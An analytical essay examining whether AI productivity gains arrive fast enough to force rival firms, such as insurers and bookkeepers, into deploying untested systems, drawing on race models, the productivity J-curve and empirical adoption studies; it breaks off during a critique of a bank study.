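# Do productivity gains from AI arrive fast enough to force competitors to deploy it?

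## The argument and its steps

Firms often adopt a new technology because their rivals have. With artificial intelligence, this pattern has become a safety concern. The argument is that if AI makes the firms that use it more productive, their competitors must adopt it too or lose business, and in their hurry they will deploy systems before testing them enough. Writers on AI policy usually make this argument in a sentence or two, but it contains several economic claims, most of them about speed.

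In July 2025, for example, the insurer Allianz launched a system in Australia that handles claims for food spoiled in power cuts. Allianz had the system running in under 100 days. Its *How Agentic AI Is Transforming Insurance Claims Processing* describes seven AI agents, programs that each plan and carry out one part of a job. One checks the customer's cover, another checks whether the weather that day matches the claim, and another looks for signs of fraud. The last writes up the file for an employee, who decides on the payment.

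Now take a second insurer that sells home policies to the same people and still has staff do all of this work. It has a system of its own in development and has not finished testing it. An untested system may turn down valid claims or pay fraudulent ones. If the second insurer waits, its rival settles claims sooner and perhaps more cheaply. If it goes ahead, its customers find the faults. The argument that it will go ahead has four premises:

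1. Adopting AI raises a firm's productivity soon.
2. The gain lets the firm take sales or profit from its rivals.
3. The rivals respond by deploying AI themselves, and not by waiting, specialising or accepting lower margins.
4. Responding in time means cutting tests.

The conclusion depends on all four steps. If the saving on claims takes ten years to appear, nobody has to hurry. If Allianz keeps the saving as profit and its service stays the same, the second insurer's customers have no reason to leave. The second insurer might also survive by serving customers who want to talk to a person. Or it might deploy AI as Allianz did and still have time to test it.

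The technology itself does not hold the second insurer back. AI systems in late 2026 can read documents, write text and software, operate other programs and complete jobs with many steps under little supervision. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, estimated that agents could reliably finish coding tasks that take a programmer about half an hour. As of December, agents often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They still make errors, and Bengio and colleagues judged that the available techniques did not reduce failure rates enough for many high-stakes uses.

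### Who makes the argument

The best-known version of the argument is in the same report, where Bengio and colleagues write that firms that invest heavily in reducing risk may fall behind firms that put speed first. A company that delays a model for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how this can spread. One company cuts its safety testing, others feel pressure to match it, and all of them end up spending less on safety than they would like while their relative positions stay about the same. Many specialists take this seriously. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues had 272 experts rate 24 AI risks in late 2025. "Competitive dynamics", meaning a race that raises the risk of releasing unsafe and error-prone systems, tied with dangerous capabilities for the highest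 rating, at 3.49 on a five-point scale of severity. The study presents these ratings only as a measure of what experts believe.

All three works are mainly about AI developers, the companies that build the models, and in places also about states. The second insurer is an adopter, a company that uses AI in a business that sells something else. Economists have modeled races between developers, and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) lists several of these models. But a developer that releases its model late and an insurer that automates its claims late do not lose the same things at the same speed, so even good evidence that developers cut tests would not settle the case about insurers.

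### Productivity, adoption and deployment

Labour productivity is output per hour worked or per worker. Total factor productivity, or TFP, is output per unit of all measured inputs, labour and capital combined. Companies tend to report labour productivity in press releases, but their rivals have more to fear from gains in TFP. According to Beinsure's *Home insurtech Hippo launches AI claims workflow to support 35% more volume* (2026), the American home insurer Hippo designed its new AI workflow to handle 30–35% more claims with its current staff. If the workflow performs as designed, labour productivity in claims handling would rise by about a third, but TFP would rise by less because Hippo also has to pay for the software.

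Suppose a claims department spends 80 on staff and 20 on software and offices. It brings in AI and handles 30% more claims with the same people, while its spending on software and offices rises to 30. Labour productivity is up 30%. Total inputs have gone from 100 to 110, so total factor productivity is up by 1.30 divided by 1.10, or about 18%. The cost of handling one claim has fallen by about 15%, which the firm can use to undercut competitors.

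Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* reports that small Australian claims take under one day to process, down from around seven. Claims probably spent much of that week in a queue, since staff dealt with bigger losses first after a storm, so the shorter processing time is weak evidence of how many hours of work Allianz saved. Customers may still prefer the faster insurer, in which case premise 2, that the first firm takes business from its rivals, could hold with hardly any gain in productivity.

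Economists often class AI as a general-purpose technology, one that firms use across most of the economy, that keeps improving and that prompts further inventions. Electricity is the standard example. This is a reason to be cautious about premise 1, that gains come soon. Firms have to spend on training and reorganisation before they benefit from such a technology, and measured productivity can even fall before it rises, a pattern known as the productivity J-curve.

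Adoption also differs from deployment. A firm adopts a technology when it starts using it in any part of its work, including trials. It deploys an AI system when it puts the system into live operation, where errors have real consequences. Surveys mostly measure adoption, which can be much higher than deployment. EIOPA (2026), the European Union's insurance supervisor, surveyed 347 insurers in 25 countries about generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. According to DLA Piper's *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* (2026), 65% already used it and another 23% planned to within three years. But most of the users had not gone beyond a proof of concept, a small trial to see whether the idea works, so the 65% figure overstates deployment.

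Rushed deployment, finally, means deploying AI before doing the testing the firm itself would choose if rivals were not a concern. Even that amount of testing may be too little. Bengio and colleagues point out that many harms from AI fall on third parties, so companies have too little reason to prevent them. An insurer with no competitors might test too little by its customers' standards, because a wrongly refused claim hurts the customer first. Slowing competition would not fix that problem, because competition did not cause it.

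### What "force" means

Here, competition forces a firm to deploy AI when not deploying would cost it more than deploying. This can happen without anyone ordering the firm to deploy, and regardless of what the industry as a whole would prefer. Competitive pressure is the profit a firm loses by not deploying when its rivals do.

The fullest recent statement of the logic comes from Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a working paper that first appeared in December 2025 and that its author revised in November 2026. Dasdan models firms that have all just become more productive by the same factor. Each can keep its output level and shorten working hours, or keep the hours and sell more. Total market revenue is fixed, and each firm's share of the money equals its share of the output. Every firm then expands, provided that the revenue it would lose by holding back alone exceeds the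 operating costs it would save. Market shares end up where they began, and each firm has paid to run the longer hours. All of them would have earned more if all had held back. (Buyers are outside the model, and they may well gain from the extra output.)

Dasdan's firms already have a gain and are deciding what to do with it, which is a slightly different question from the insurer's. But the same method of dividing a market can be applied to adoption. Suppose ten identical firms share a market of 100 a year, so that each receives 10, and AI raises a firm's output with the same staff. If nine firms adopt AI and their output rises by half, the tenth receives 100 × 1 / (1 + 9 × 1.5), or 6.9.

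| Rise in output from AI | Revenue of a firm that adopts alone | Revenue of a firm that alone holds out | Revenue lost by holding out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 14.3 | 6.9 | 3.1 |
| 10% | 10.9 | 9.2 | 0.8 |
| 2% | 10.2 | 9.8 | 0.2 |

If every firm adopts, each is back at 10, minus the cost of adopting, say 0.5 a year. With a 10% gain, each firm does better to adopt whatever the others do, so competition fully forces adoption, and all ten end up 0.5 worse off than when they started. With a 2% gain, no firm adopts, because even the first mover would earn only an extra 0.2 a year, less than the 0.5 it would spend.

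Dasdan is most often quoted for claims that small gains are enough to force firms to adopt AI. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add at most about 0.55% to total factor productivity (TFP) across the whole economy over ten years. Dasdan replies that the incentive does not depend on large effects, because firms may be unable to give up even marginal efficiencies once competitors have them. He argues this without deriving it from the model, and he attaches two conditions: the gain must cover the cost of adopting, and whether a gain of a given size creates the pressure depends on the payoffs. The table supports him up to a point, because any gain by a rival, however small, causes the other firm some loss. But the loss shrinks with the gain, while the cost of adopting may not, and for an untested system that cost includes its mistakes. So small gains are enough only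 where adopting costs even less.

Pressure strong enough to make a firm deploy eventually may be much too weak to make it skip three months of testing. The table shows the loss from holding out for a full year. A firm in the 10% row that tests for three months longer than its rivals loses about a quarter of 0.8, or 2% of its annual revenue, and even that assumes customers switch immediately.

### The four lags

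Four delays separate a new technology from a rival's response. The first is between availability and adoption. For example, the first insurer starts a trial some months after models that can read a claim go on sale. The second is between adoption and productivity gain, while the insurer connects the system to its records, tests it and retrains staff before its claims cost less to handle. The third is between that gain and rivals' lost sales. Household policies commonly run for a year, so even a customer who notices a cheaper premium the day it appears may not switch until renewal. The fourth is between lost sales and rivals' response, while a second insurer works out why its renewals are down and responds.

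An insurer might begin a trial in January, have cheaper claims by October and cut its premiums then. Its rival would lose customers throughout the next year and see a clear trend by the autumn. If the rival had also begun a trial in that first January, it would have had well over a year and a half to test by then. If it had waited for the trend, it would have to test while customers left. The lags are the same in both cases, and the only difference is when the rival chose to start. A rival that waited may be able to make up some time, since the insurers in EIOPA's survey relied heavily on outside suppliers and often bought finished products.

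The argument so far relies on realised gains, which already show in a firm's results, but a race can also run on gains that managers only forecast. The middle lags then disappear. The second insurer's board reads that its rival has automated claims, assumes that cheaper premiums will follow, and acts the same month, perhaps before the rival has saved anything. EIOPA's respondents named efficiency and lower costs as their main reason for bringing in generative AI, and most of them had only run trials, so they were spending on the basis of a forecast. Premises 1 and 2, that gains come soon and take business from rivals, can be false and still drive the race if enough managers believe them. The belief has to be strong, though, because managers can also forecast the damage from a bad claims system.

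State Farm, one of the largest American insurers, shows how hard it can be to tell the two apart from outside. Fortune (2026) reported in May that the company was using AI to speed up claims. Business Report's *State Farm’s AI-driven operational restructuring sparks agent backlash*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that it will also move its sales agents to new contracts from 2027 and give AI a larger part in how they sell, to compete with digitally focused rivals. PYMNTS's *State Farm Bets on AI to Take Back Number One* notes that the company had just lost the first place it had held since the Second World War. State Farm has lost sales and is responding, but insurers also lose first place over prices and advertising, so the lost ranking alone does not show that a rival's AI took the customers. A reorganisation that starts in 2027 also seems to leave time for tests.

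### The opposing claim

The main reply to the argument is that the lags leave firms time to test AI. Whatever delays one firm's gains from AI also delays the threat to its competitors. If the first insurer takes two years to profit from AI, the second has most of two years before being late hurts it. Dasdan himself reports that Acemoglu conceded in an October 2026 interview that AI agents had arrived faster than he expected, but maintained that firms were slow to adopt AI in production.

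European insurers follow this pattern. They started with internal work, which made up 64% of the uses they reported to EIOPA, and most of their customer-facing applications were still trials. Nearly half had a written AI policy, up from a quarter in 2023. However, the survey was published in February 2026, before the agents now on sale were released, and industries without supervisors may move faster than insurance. Slow deployment could also mean either that insurers feel pressure to deploy but are still testing first, or that the pressure has not yet arrived.

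A second reply, which does not depend on time, is that competition does not always reduce safety. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that liability, coordination and the value of a reliable product can all change the outcome. An insurer that wrongly refuses claims loses customers, just as an expensive one does. In 2025, Allianz processed 49.7% of its German pet insurance claims with no employee involved. It says that it sends a case to a person whenever the system is uncertain, and that in Australia it also passes possible rejections to experienced staff. This is the company's own account, and it does not include how much testing came before the launch. But by that account, Allianz deployed before many rivals and kept its checks on the decisions most likely to hurt a customer.

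## Why productivity can fall before it rises

The argument that firms have time to test AI depends mostly on one of the four lags, the delay between adopting a technology and gaining from it. Economists attribute this delay to the complementary investments in training, data, software and reorganisation that a general-purpose technology needs before it produces gains. Firms spend the money at the start and benefit later, and accountants mostly record the spending as an ordinary expense.

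*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) turned this idea into a formula for the error in official productivity figures. Its J-curve plots that error, which is measured TFP growth minus true TFP growth. Measured growth is too low early on and too high later.

### How the accounts go wrong

In their 2018 draft, Brynjolfsson and colleagues give the example of a company that moves its customers to online ordering. Its staff spend months building the software and teaching customers to use it, so they make fewer goods for sale. The company has produced something valuable, but its balance sheet does not list it. Productivity, measured as sales divided by inputs, therefore appears to fall. When the system later brings in orders, sales rise with the same recorded inputs, and measured productivity rises by more than actual productivity.

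The formula, from the 2020 revision of the working paper, adds up these two errors:

Δ = η × (g_A − g_I) + (1 − η) × (r_U × U / Y) × g_U

- Δ is measured TFP growth minus true TFP growth.
- η is the share of all output, recorded or not, that consists of unrecorded intangible investment. (It equals φI / (Y + φI), where I is the amount of that investment and φ is its price.)
- Y is recorded output.
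- g_A is measured TFP growth.
- g_I is the growth rate of intangible investment.
- U is the stock of intangible capital already built, and g_U is its growth rate.
- r_U is what a year's use of one unit of that capital is worth, so r_U × U / Y is the value of using all of it, relative to recorded output.

The term before the plus sign accounts for missing output and is negative when intangible investment grows faster than measured productivity. The term after it accounts for missing input and is positive while the stock is growing. The formula assumes competitive markets and constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling all inputs doubles output.

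Suppose measured TFP grows by 1% a year throughout. In the early years, intangible investment makes up 3% of all output and grows by 40% a year. The intangible stock grows by 50% a year but is so new that its use is worth only 1% of recorded output. Then Δ is 0.03 × (1% − 40%) + 0.97 × 0.01 × 50%, or about −0.7 percentage points, so true growth is 1.7%. Later, investment levels off at 5% of all output and grows by 3% a year, while the stock grows by 8% a year and its use is worth 6% of recorded output. Δ is then about +0.4 points, so true growth is 0.6%.

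### The American estimate

Nobody publishes figures for most intangible investment, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues inferred it from the stock market. If investors value a company at more than its recorded assets are worth, part of the difference should be the value of assets missing from its accounts. Among listed American companies between 1962 and 2017, a dollar of ordinary recorded assets was associated with about a dollar of market value, while a dollar of accumulated research spending was associated with roughly $1.50 to $2.80, depending on what else the calculation held constant.

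They had no comparable company data for computers and software, so they assumed that each dollar of this capital was associated with $10 of market value, slightly below an older estimate of about $12 (standard error $4). They also assumed that intangible capital grows as fast as recorded capital, which lets them drop U from the formula. True TFP growth is then (1 − η) × g_A + η × (g_I − g_K), where g_K is the growth rate of recorded capital.

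On these assumptions, American TFP was 15.9% above the official measure at the end of 2017, up from 11.3% at the end of 2004. Most of the gap comes from software, where spending had grown quickly since the 1990s. Computer hardware adds about three percentage points. Research spending creates plenty of intangible capital but adds nothing to the gap, because companies had invested in it at a steady pace for decades and the two errors nearly cancelled out. The 15.9% is a rough estimate. It shrinks if the ratio is lower than ten to one, and the 2018 draft put it at 22%.

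The correction also doesn't explain why American productivity growth slowed after 2004. Measured TFP growth was 1.23 percentage points a year lower in 2005–2017 than in 1995–2004. Corrected growth was 1.49 points lower, because the correction adds more to the earlier period. The J-curve therefore doesn't always explain weak productivity growth, since including the hidden investment can make a slowdown look worse.

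Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the effects of AI were "small but growing". American economic growth was 0.55 percentage points a year slower in 2010–2017 than in 2000–2007, a shortfall worth about $107 billion in 2017. Companies' recorded investment in AI in 2016 was between $26 billion and $39 billion. For AI alone to explain the shortfall, firms would have had to make $2.70 to $4.10 of unrecorded investment for each recorded dollar. Brynjolfsson and colleagues thought this possible for 2017, given the ratio of unrecorded to recorded investment they used for computers, but unlikely for earlier years, when firms spent far less on AI. These estimates predate generative AI, so they don't cover firms buying AI agents in 2026.

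### Two kinds of dip

The formula describes a measurement dip, in which the firm produces as much as before but part of what it produces is intangible capital, which nobody counts as output. In an adjustment dip, the firm actually produces less, because staff make mistakes with the new system, work piles up between departments, and people redo by hand what the software got wrong.

Real losses and mismeasurement are hard to separate in practice, and one project can cause both. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat adjustment costs as another form of intangible investment, since a company that wanted the same working system would have to bear them too. That is reasonable for national statistics, but the distinction matters more to a competitor, and there is reason to think the real losses are large. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) attributes the early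 losses of factories that used AI to costly adjustment and "not just mismeasurement".

The term "measurement problem" also covers cases where AI improves quality but a count of output misses the improvement. *Position* (2026), which argues that adopting AI does not guarantee higher productivity, accepts that measurement matters but holds that a badly organised firm will miss the benefits whichever measure is used. Better quality affects rivals sooner than intangible capital does, because customers notice it immediately, as they would with Allianz's faster claims, while a redesign of the claims department wins no customers until it works.

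### An example with a break-even point

Take a bookkeeping firm that sells 100 of work a year and spends 100 on staff, software and offices. It adopts AI and keeps its spending at 100. For two years it sells 95, and from the third year it sells 104. By the end of year two it has given up 10. At 4 a year it needs another two and a half years to recover that, so it breaks even four and a half years after starting. (With interest at 10% a year, it breaks even early in year six.)

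| Year | Work sold | Measured TFP | True TFP if the dip is one of measurement | True TFP if the dip is one of adjustment | Running total against not adopting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 95 | 100 | 95 | −5 |
| 2 | 95 | 95 | 100 | 95 | −10 |
| 3 | 104 | 104 | 101 | 104 | −6 |
| 4 | 104 | 104 | 101 | 104 | −2 |
| 5 | 104 | 104 | 101 | 104 | +2 |

In a measurement dip, the staff spend part of years one and two writing new procedures and preparing client records for the software. That work is worth the 5 missing from measured output, so true output is still 100. From year three the firm uses those procedures and records. If a year's use is worth 3, total inputs are 103 and true TFP is 104 divided by 103, or about 101 with the starting level set at 100. In an adjustment dip, the staff spend all their time on clients' books, but the software files invoices under the wrong heading and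 they have to correct the errors. The firm gets nothing from the lost work except a system that runs properly in year three.

A competitor's financial accounts look the same whether the dip is one of measurement or adjustment, so a rival cannot use them to tell which is happening. If the dip is one of measurement, the rival may relax because the competitor's sales are falling, while the competitor is two years into building something that will undercut it. Job advertisements and training programmes would be better warnings than the sales figures. If the dip is one of adjustment, the competitor really is weaker. Its clients get their accounts late or with errors, and the rival may win some of those clients.

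In both cases the rival first faces a competitor with lower costs at the start of year three, when a unit of work costs the adopter 100 divided by 104, or 0.96, down from 1.00 before adoption. The adopter's break-even point in year five doesn't matter to the rival. The adopter can't recover its 10 by keeping prices high if clients would leave, so the price it can afford to charge depends on its current costs. A firm with patient investors could cut prices even earlier, in expectation of lower costs, and the rival would then feel the pressure during the dip.

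Two years gives a rival less time to test than it seems, because the rival has to go through a dip of its own. If it waits to adopt until its competitor's prices fall in year three, and then has the same two years of disruption, its unit cost rises to 1.05 while its competitor's is 0.96. For those two years, its unit cost is more than 9% higher. If it had started in year one, it would never have fallen behind.

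The late rival also cannot simply do the work twice as fast. The model behind the J-curve assumes that adjustment costs rise more than proportionally with the speed of investment, and the 2018 draft gives this as a reason firms cannot instantly copy what their competitors have built. Skipping tests may not shorten the dip either. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted programming, counts checking the output among the complementary investments that firms have neglected. If so, a firm that cuts its tests is cutting one of the investments that make the technology productive.

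### Cases that fit badly

Some tools save time within a week. The bookkeeping firm might buy a program that reads receipts and save its staff hours from the first day, with almost no training. The theory does not predict a J-curve in this case. In the 2018 draft, Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that a technology that needed no changes to a firm's processes would raise output immediately. A rival that tests such a tool for three months goes without the savings for three months, so the argument that lags leave time for testing fails here. The rival's loss is small, however, since it can have the tool running a week after it finishes testing. When a technology causes a deep dip in productivity, the pressure to deploy it arrives late, but a firm that has not prepared then needs years to catch up.

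Other projects fail. The bookkeeping firm sells 95 for two years, gives up, and goes back to 100 for good. McElheran and colleagues mention the Swedish payments company Klarna, which replaced many employees with chatbots and had to hire people back because the quality was poor. At the end of year two, the accounts of a firm whose project will fail look the same as those of a firm about to reach 104. The theory allows for failures, because it requires intangible investment to repay its cost only on average, but they lengthen the average wait. If half of all adopters reach 104 and the other half return to 100, the average gain is 2 a year and the group breaks even after seven years instead of four and a half. A rival that rushes its own system into use during year two is then responding to a threat that has only an even chance of arriving.

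Average productivity can also follow a J-curve that no single firm followed, when weak firms close and drop out of the data. Suppose ten firms adopt AI. Five of them sell 86 from the same inputs and five sell 104, so the average is 95. After two years the weak five close. An economist who measures only the firms still in business finds that the average has risen from 95 to 104, as in the table, although no firm has improved.

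Something similar happened in French cotton spinning. *Technology Adoption and Productivity Growth* (Juhász, Squicciarini and Voigtländer, 2020) found that the productivity of mechanised mills rose by 82% between 1806 and 1840, largely because the least productive mills closed and better ones opened. The industry as a whole gained, but few of the early adopters survived a dip and came out ahead.

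### What would refute it

The J-curve, in which productivity falls before it rises, is easy to fit to almost any result. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* places AI-assisted programming at the bottom of the curve because firms have the tools but lack the habits and checks to go with them. That may be right, but a tool that was not very useful would produce the same disappointing results. In February, Brynjolfsson argued that the American economy was moving into a "harvest phase", the upward part of the curve (Ma, 2026, *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). He cited productivity growth of about 2.7% in 2025, against a ten-year average of 1.4%, according to The Decoder, which also notes that he co-founded an AI consulting firm. In May, Fortune reported that productivity growth had slowed in the first quarter of 2026. A single quarter proves little,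 but a believer in the J-curve could explain the slowdown as easily as the rise.

The definition of a general-purpose technology can also make the J-curve claim hard to test. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that large intangible investment could be used to test whether a technology is general-purpose. If AI turned out to need little of it, someone could conclude that AI was never a general-purpose technology and still claim that such technologies have J-curves. A testable version of the claim therefore has to be about AI in a particular use and include a date.

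For bookkeeping firms, the prediction might be that those adopting AI will be less productive than similar firms for two years and more productive by year four. The prediction is wrong if the adopters as a group, including any that closed, are still only level with the others in year four. It is also wrong if they are ahead from the first month without having spent anything on training or reorganisation, and in that case rivals have less time to respond than the theory implies.

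If complementary investment explains the dip and the later rise, firms that spend more on training and redesign should have larger gains later. The explanation fails if later gains are unrelated to that spending, or if the dip is just as deep at firms that spent nothing. Records of working time would help to show whether the dip is a real disruption or a result of how productivity is measured. If staff do as much client work per hour as before but spend fewer hours on it because they are building the new system, the dip is a result of measurement. If they do less client work per hour, the disruption is real.

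Stock prices are a weaker check. Companies in a measurement dip should have market values above the value of their recorded assets, but so should companies that investors are too optimistic about.

All of these tests require knowing when each firm adopted AI. McElheran and colleagues had data on tens of thousands of American manufacturers but could not observe the exact year of adoption, so they could not say when the losses turn into gains.

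## Evidence of losses after adoption

McElheran and colleagues had no adoption dates, so they could not track each factory's decline and recovery. They used two US Census Bureau surveys, covering 2017 and 2021, to compare businesses that used more AI with businesses that used less. Both surveys predate ChatGPT, so the AI in them is mostly software that recognises images, forecasts demand or predicts when a machine will break. The paper's figures differ between versions. Unless the text gives another date, the figures below come from the December 2025 draft, which is marked as preliminary.

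### What the factory surveys found

McElheran and colleagues had survey answers from about 28,500 factories for 2021. Plant managers reported how far they relied on AI in six kinds of work, such as quality control and equipment maintenance, and which AI technologies they used in production. Technologies that a plant was only testing did not count, so this survey comes closer to measuring deployment than most. About 23% of American factories used any AI. The researchers combined the answers into an index and report results per standard deviation, a measure of how far a typical plant lies from the average.

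Among factories of similar size in the same industry, total factor productivity was 1.33% lower for each standard deviation of AI use, after also allowing for management, age and the amount of machinery. Labour productivity barely differed, but AI users needed more capital to get about the same output from each worker. Before any of these adjustments, value added, which is sales minus materials and other bought-in inputs, was about 10% higher for each standard deviation of AI use. That advantage almost disappeared in comparisons of similar-sized factories in the same industry, because big factories use more AI and produce more with or without it.

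The 2017 survey also let researchers compare firms with their own past. It covered about 55,000 manufacturers, and the researchers assumed that almost none of them had used AI in 2012. Between 2012 and 2017, firms lost about 1.9% of total factor productivity (TFP) for each standard deviation increase in AI use. Consistently bad management cannot distort this result, because each firm is compared with itself.

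Firms that turned to AI because they were already slipping could still account for some of the loss. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026), by the same team, reports that a plant's earlier productivity did not predict whether it used AI. However, the December draft contains weak evidence that plants with low productivity in 2019 used more AI in 2021, so part of the 1.33% loss may predate the AI.

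### The 44% estimate

To get closer to cause and effect, the researchers used an instrumental variable, which is something that makes a firm more likely to use AI but has no other connection to its productivity. Researchers compare firms with and without it and attribute any difference in productivity to the extra AI use it caused.

The 2021 survey asked managers what had stopped or delayed their use of AI, and about 12% named a lack of AI expertise at the plant. The instrument for AI use is whether a manager did not report this obstacle. Plants whose managers did not report it scored 0.083 standard deviations higher on the AI index and had about 6% lower labour productivity. Scaled up to a full standard deviation of AI use, the estimated losses are 54% in labour productivity and 44% in TFP, with a margin of error on the TFP loss from about 13% to 65%.

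McElheran and colleagues' estimate of a 44% productivity loss applies only to marginal adopters, the roughly 3% of plants in the sample that used more AI because they happened to have the skills. The estimate uses expertise as an instrument for AI use, so it cannot measure the effect on plants that would adopt AI anyway and hire the experts they needed, or on plants that would not adopt it even with experts on staff. The marginal adopters were 60% less likely than the average plant to be highly digitalised, so they probably had poor data for an AI system to learn from. They were also about half as likely to share a site with the company's headquarters.

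The scaling also magnifies any flaw in the instrument. Managers who see no shortage of AI skills might be overconfident in general, which might make their plants less productive. McElheran and colleagues checked this on two groups in which the answer about expertise had no effect on AI use: workshops that make small custom batches, and firms with a single plant. Labour productivity in these groups was 2% and 1% lower where managers reported no shortage, and both gaps could be due to chance. But if 2 of the original 6 points had nothing to do with AI, the estimated loss of labour productivity would drop from 54% to about 40%, so the direction of the result is more certain than its size.

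The team also tried a different instrument, whether managers said AI was already in wide use at the plant, and found no loss at those plants. Managers who believe in AI enough to use it widely in a factory seem to have either better reasons for adopting it or better conditions for using it.

### Why the loss looks real

McElheran and colleagues found signs that AI disrupted production itself, which suggests that the dip was not only one of measurement. Among the marginal adopters, a standard deviation more AI use added about $2.9 million to the yearly change in the stock of half-finished goods. American factories have spent decades keeping that stock low, because goods pile up when one stage of production gets out of step with the next. The same plants cut their workforce by about 43%. They also had about 50% more robots, though the average plant had fewer than two. The robots are weaker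 evidence of a loss, since a factory can buy one without losing output, but they suggest that AI changed the physical work as well as the software.

Plants at least 25 years old had an estimated TFP loss of about 68% per standard deviation, while younger plants had no measurable loss. Older factories have had time to build up productive routines, which AI can disrupt. In a car plant that McElheran and colleagues describe, workers wrote problems on whiteboards as they arose, and managers used the notes to improve work at all similar stations. At old plants, AI use led managers to drop such practices. Fewer shop-floor workers reviewed the production figures, and fewer knew the production targets.

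To estimate how much this mattered, the researchers took the value of such practices from an earlier field experiment in Indian factories. Abandoning them would lower an old plant's TFP by about 32%, which they describe as roughly half of the 68% loss. But percentage losses compound, so a plant that has lost 32% must lose another 53% of what remains to reach a 68% loss. Calculated that way, the abandoned practices explain about a third of the loss, which is also the share that McElheran and colleagues gave in April 2025.

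### Growth among the survivors

The J-curve also predicts a recovery. McElheran and colleagues followed the firms in the 2017 survey until 2021 and found that those that used more AI at the start grew faster. For each additional standard deviation of initial AI use, employment grew 0.8% more over the four years, revenue 0.5% more and labour productivity 0.3% more. Employment in manufacturing as a whole fell by 1.5% over the same period.

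Sales had fallen by 2.6% per standard deviation between 2012 and 2017, so an extra 0.5% by 2021 makes up less than a fifth of the loss. The comparison is rough because the earlier figure holds a firm's inputs constant and the later one does not. The growth figures also leave out firms that closed, and McElheran and colleagues expect that this and similar problems make the recovery look better than it was.

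The paper reports that young firms did better, with labour productivity growth of about 2% per standard deviation. The gain shrinks with age, and the estimates imply that it disappears at around 46 years. For a 25-year-old firm, about the average age in the sample, the gain is 0.3%.

### Listed companies before and after ChatGPT

The evidence so far concerns factories and an older kind of AI. *Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes* (Rice and Guerrini, 2026) covers 13,331 listed companies around the world from 2010 to 2025. It measures adoption from earnings calls, in which managers explain quarterly results to investors. A language model classified whether each mention of AI meant that the company was using, piloting or investing in it, and its classifications matched those of human readers on 87% of 500 test sentences. A company counts as an adopter once its calls include such a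 mention in two consecutive quarters.

Adopters were larger and growing faster than other companies before they adopted, so comparing the two groups directly would overstate AI's benefits. Rice and Guerrini instead matched each adopter with a company in the same sector that never adopted but had similar size, growth, margins and debt over the previous two years. This gave them 1,296 pairs.

They then ran an event study, which lines up firms by the quarter in which each one adopted, whatever the calendar date, and tracks the gap between adopters and their matches before and after. If the gap is steady before adoption and widens afterwards, adoption is a plausible cause. The gap in employment growth was steady for the six quarters before adoption. Within a year of adoption, adopters' headcount was growing about one percentage point a year more slowly than their matches', and this lasted for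 the three years studied.

Growth in revenue per employee, a rough measure of labour productivity, barely changed on average, but the direction of the change reversed between the quarters before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 and those from then on.

| Adopters' growth compared with matched companies, percentage points a year | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | −1.8 | +0.7 (could be chance) |
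| Employees | −0.3 (could be chance) | −0.7 |
| Revenue per employee | −1.4 | +1.6 (marginally significant) |

If the shortfall of 1.4 points a year lasted three years, an adopter's revenue per employee would end up about 4% below its match's. The later rise of 1.6 points is less certain, since chance alone would produce an estimate that far from zero about 7% of the time. More than 40% of the rise comes from slower headcount growth, and the part from revenue is too small to distinguish from zero.

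The rise has two possible explanations, with very different implications for how soon rivals come under pressure. It may come from companies that adopted AI before ChatGPT and were recovering from their early dip, in which case AI still takes about three years to produce gains. Or it may come from companies that adopted generative AI after 2022 and gained within a few quarters, with hardly any dip. Rice and Guerrini mention both a recovery from the J-curve and AI that replaces more labour, but they cannot separate the two because they split the results by calendar quarter. A company that adopted in early 2020 therefore appears in both columns, with its first years before ChatGPT and its third year after. In a March 2026 paper they did sort companies by adoption date, but only to study employment.

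They also acknowledge other weaknesses. A manager who talks about AI may not be using much of it. Matching accounts only for differences that show up in the accounts, so it could miss that a company was already planning to restructure when it announced AI. Rising interest rates and cost-cutting at technology companies after 2022 could also have affected the results. The data include no small private firms. The evidence of a fall in revenue also depends heavily on American technology companies. Without them, the fall over the whole period is small enough to be due to chance.

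### Profit margins at the largest American companies

A firm with a higher profit margin has more room to cut its prices. Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, studied 510 of the largest American companies from 2016 to 2025. They used the annual reports that companies must file with the securities regulator, where materially false statements are illegal. A language model scored each report from 1 (no sign that the company uses AI) to 5 (AI deeply embedded across the business).

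Yu and colleagues found that, outside the technology sector, a company's net profit margin was about 2.7 percentage points lower when it was piloting AI than when it had none, and 12.6 points higher once AI was deeply embedded. The evidence for this apparent J-curve is weak at both ends. After adjustment for events that affect a whole sector in a given year, the early dip shrank to 1.7 points, which could be due to chance. The rise remained, but it is based on only 19 non-technology companies at the deepest stage. The scoring may also have contributed to the rise. A company gets a 5, the score for the deepest stage, only if AI is central to its strategy and its financial performance, so a company that is doing well and credits AI for it is more likely to qualify. Yu and colleagues describe the results as correlations and do not claim that AI caused the higher margins.

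They also report no gain in revenue per employee, even among companies that had embedded AI deeply. Outside the technology sector, companies had about 4% lower revenue per employee while exploring or piloting AI than when they had none, and this held up when the researchers allowed for sector-wide events. Companies with deeply embedded AI were back at about their starting level.

### A design that cannot date adoption

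Studies that infer AI adoption from company documents need to date it correctly. *The Innovation Tax* (Kikuchi, 2026) concludes that generative AI lowered American banks' return on equity (profit as a share of shareholders' capital) by 4.28 percentage points. It dates a bank's adoption to the first quarter from 2023 onwards in which the bank's regulatory filings mention a term from a list. The list includes "ChatGPT" and "large language model", but also "digital transformation" and "automated underwriting", which banks were using long before then. A warning about the risks of AI would also count as adoption.

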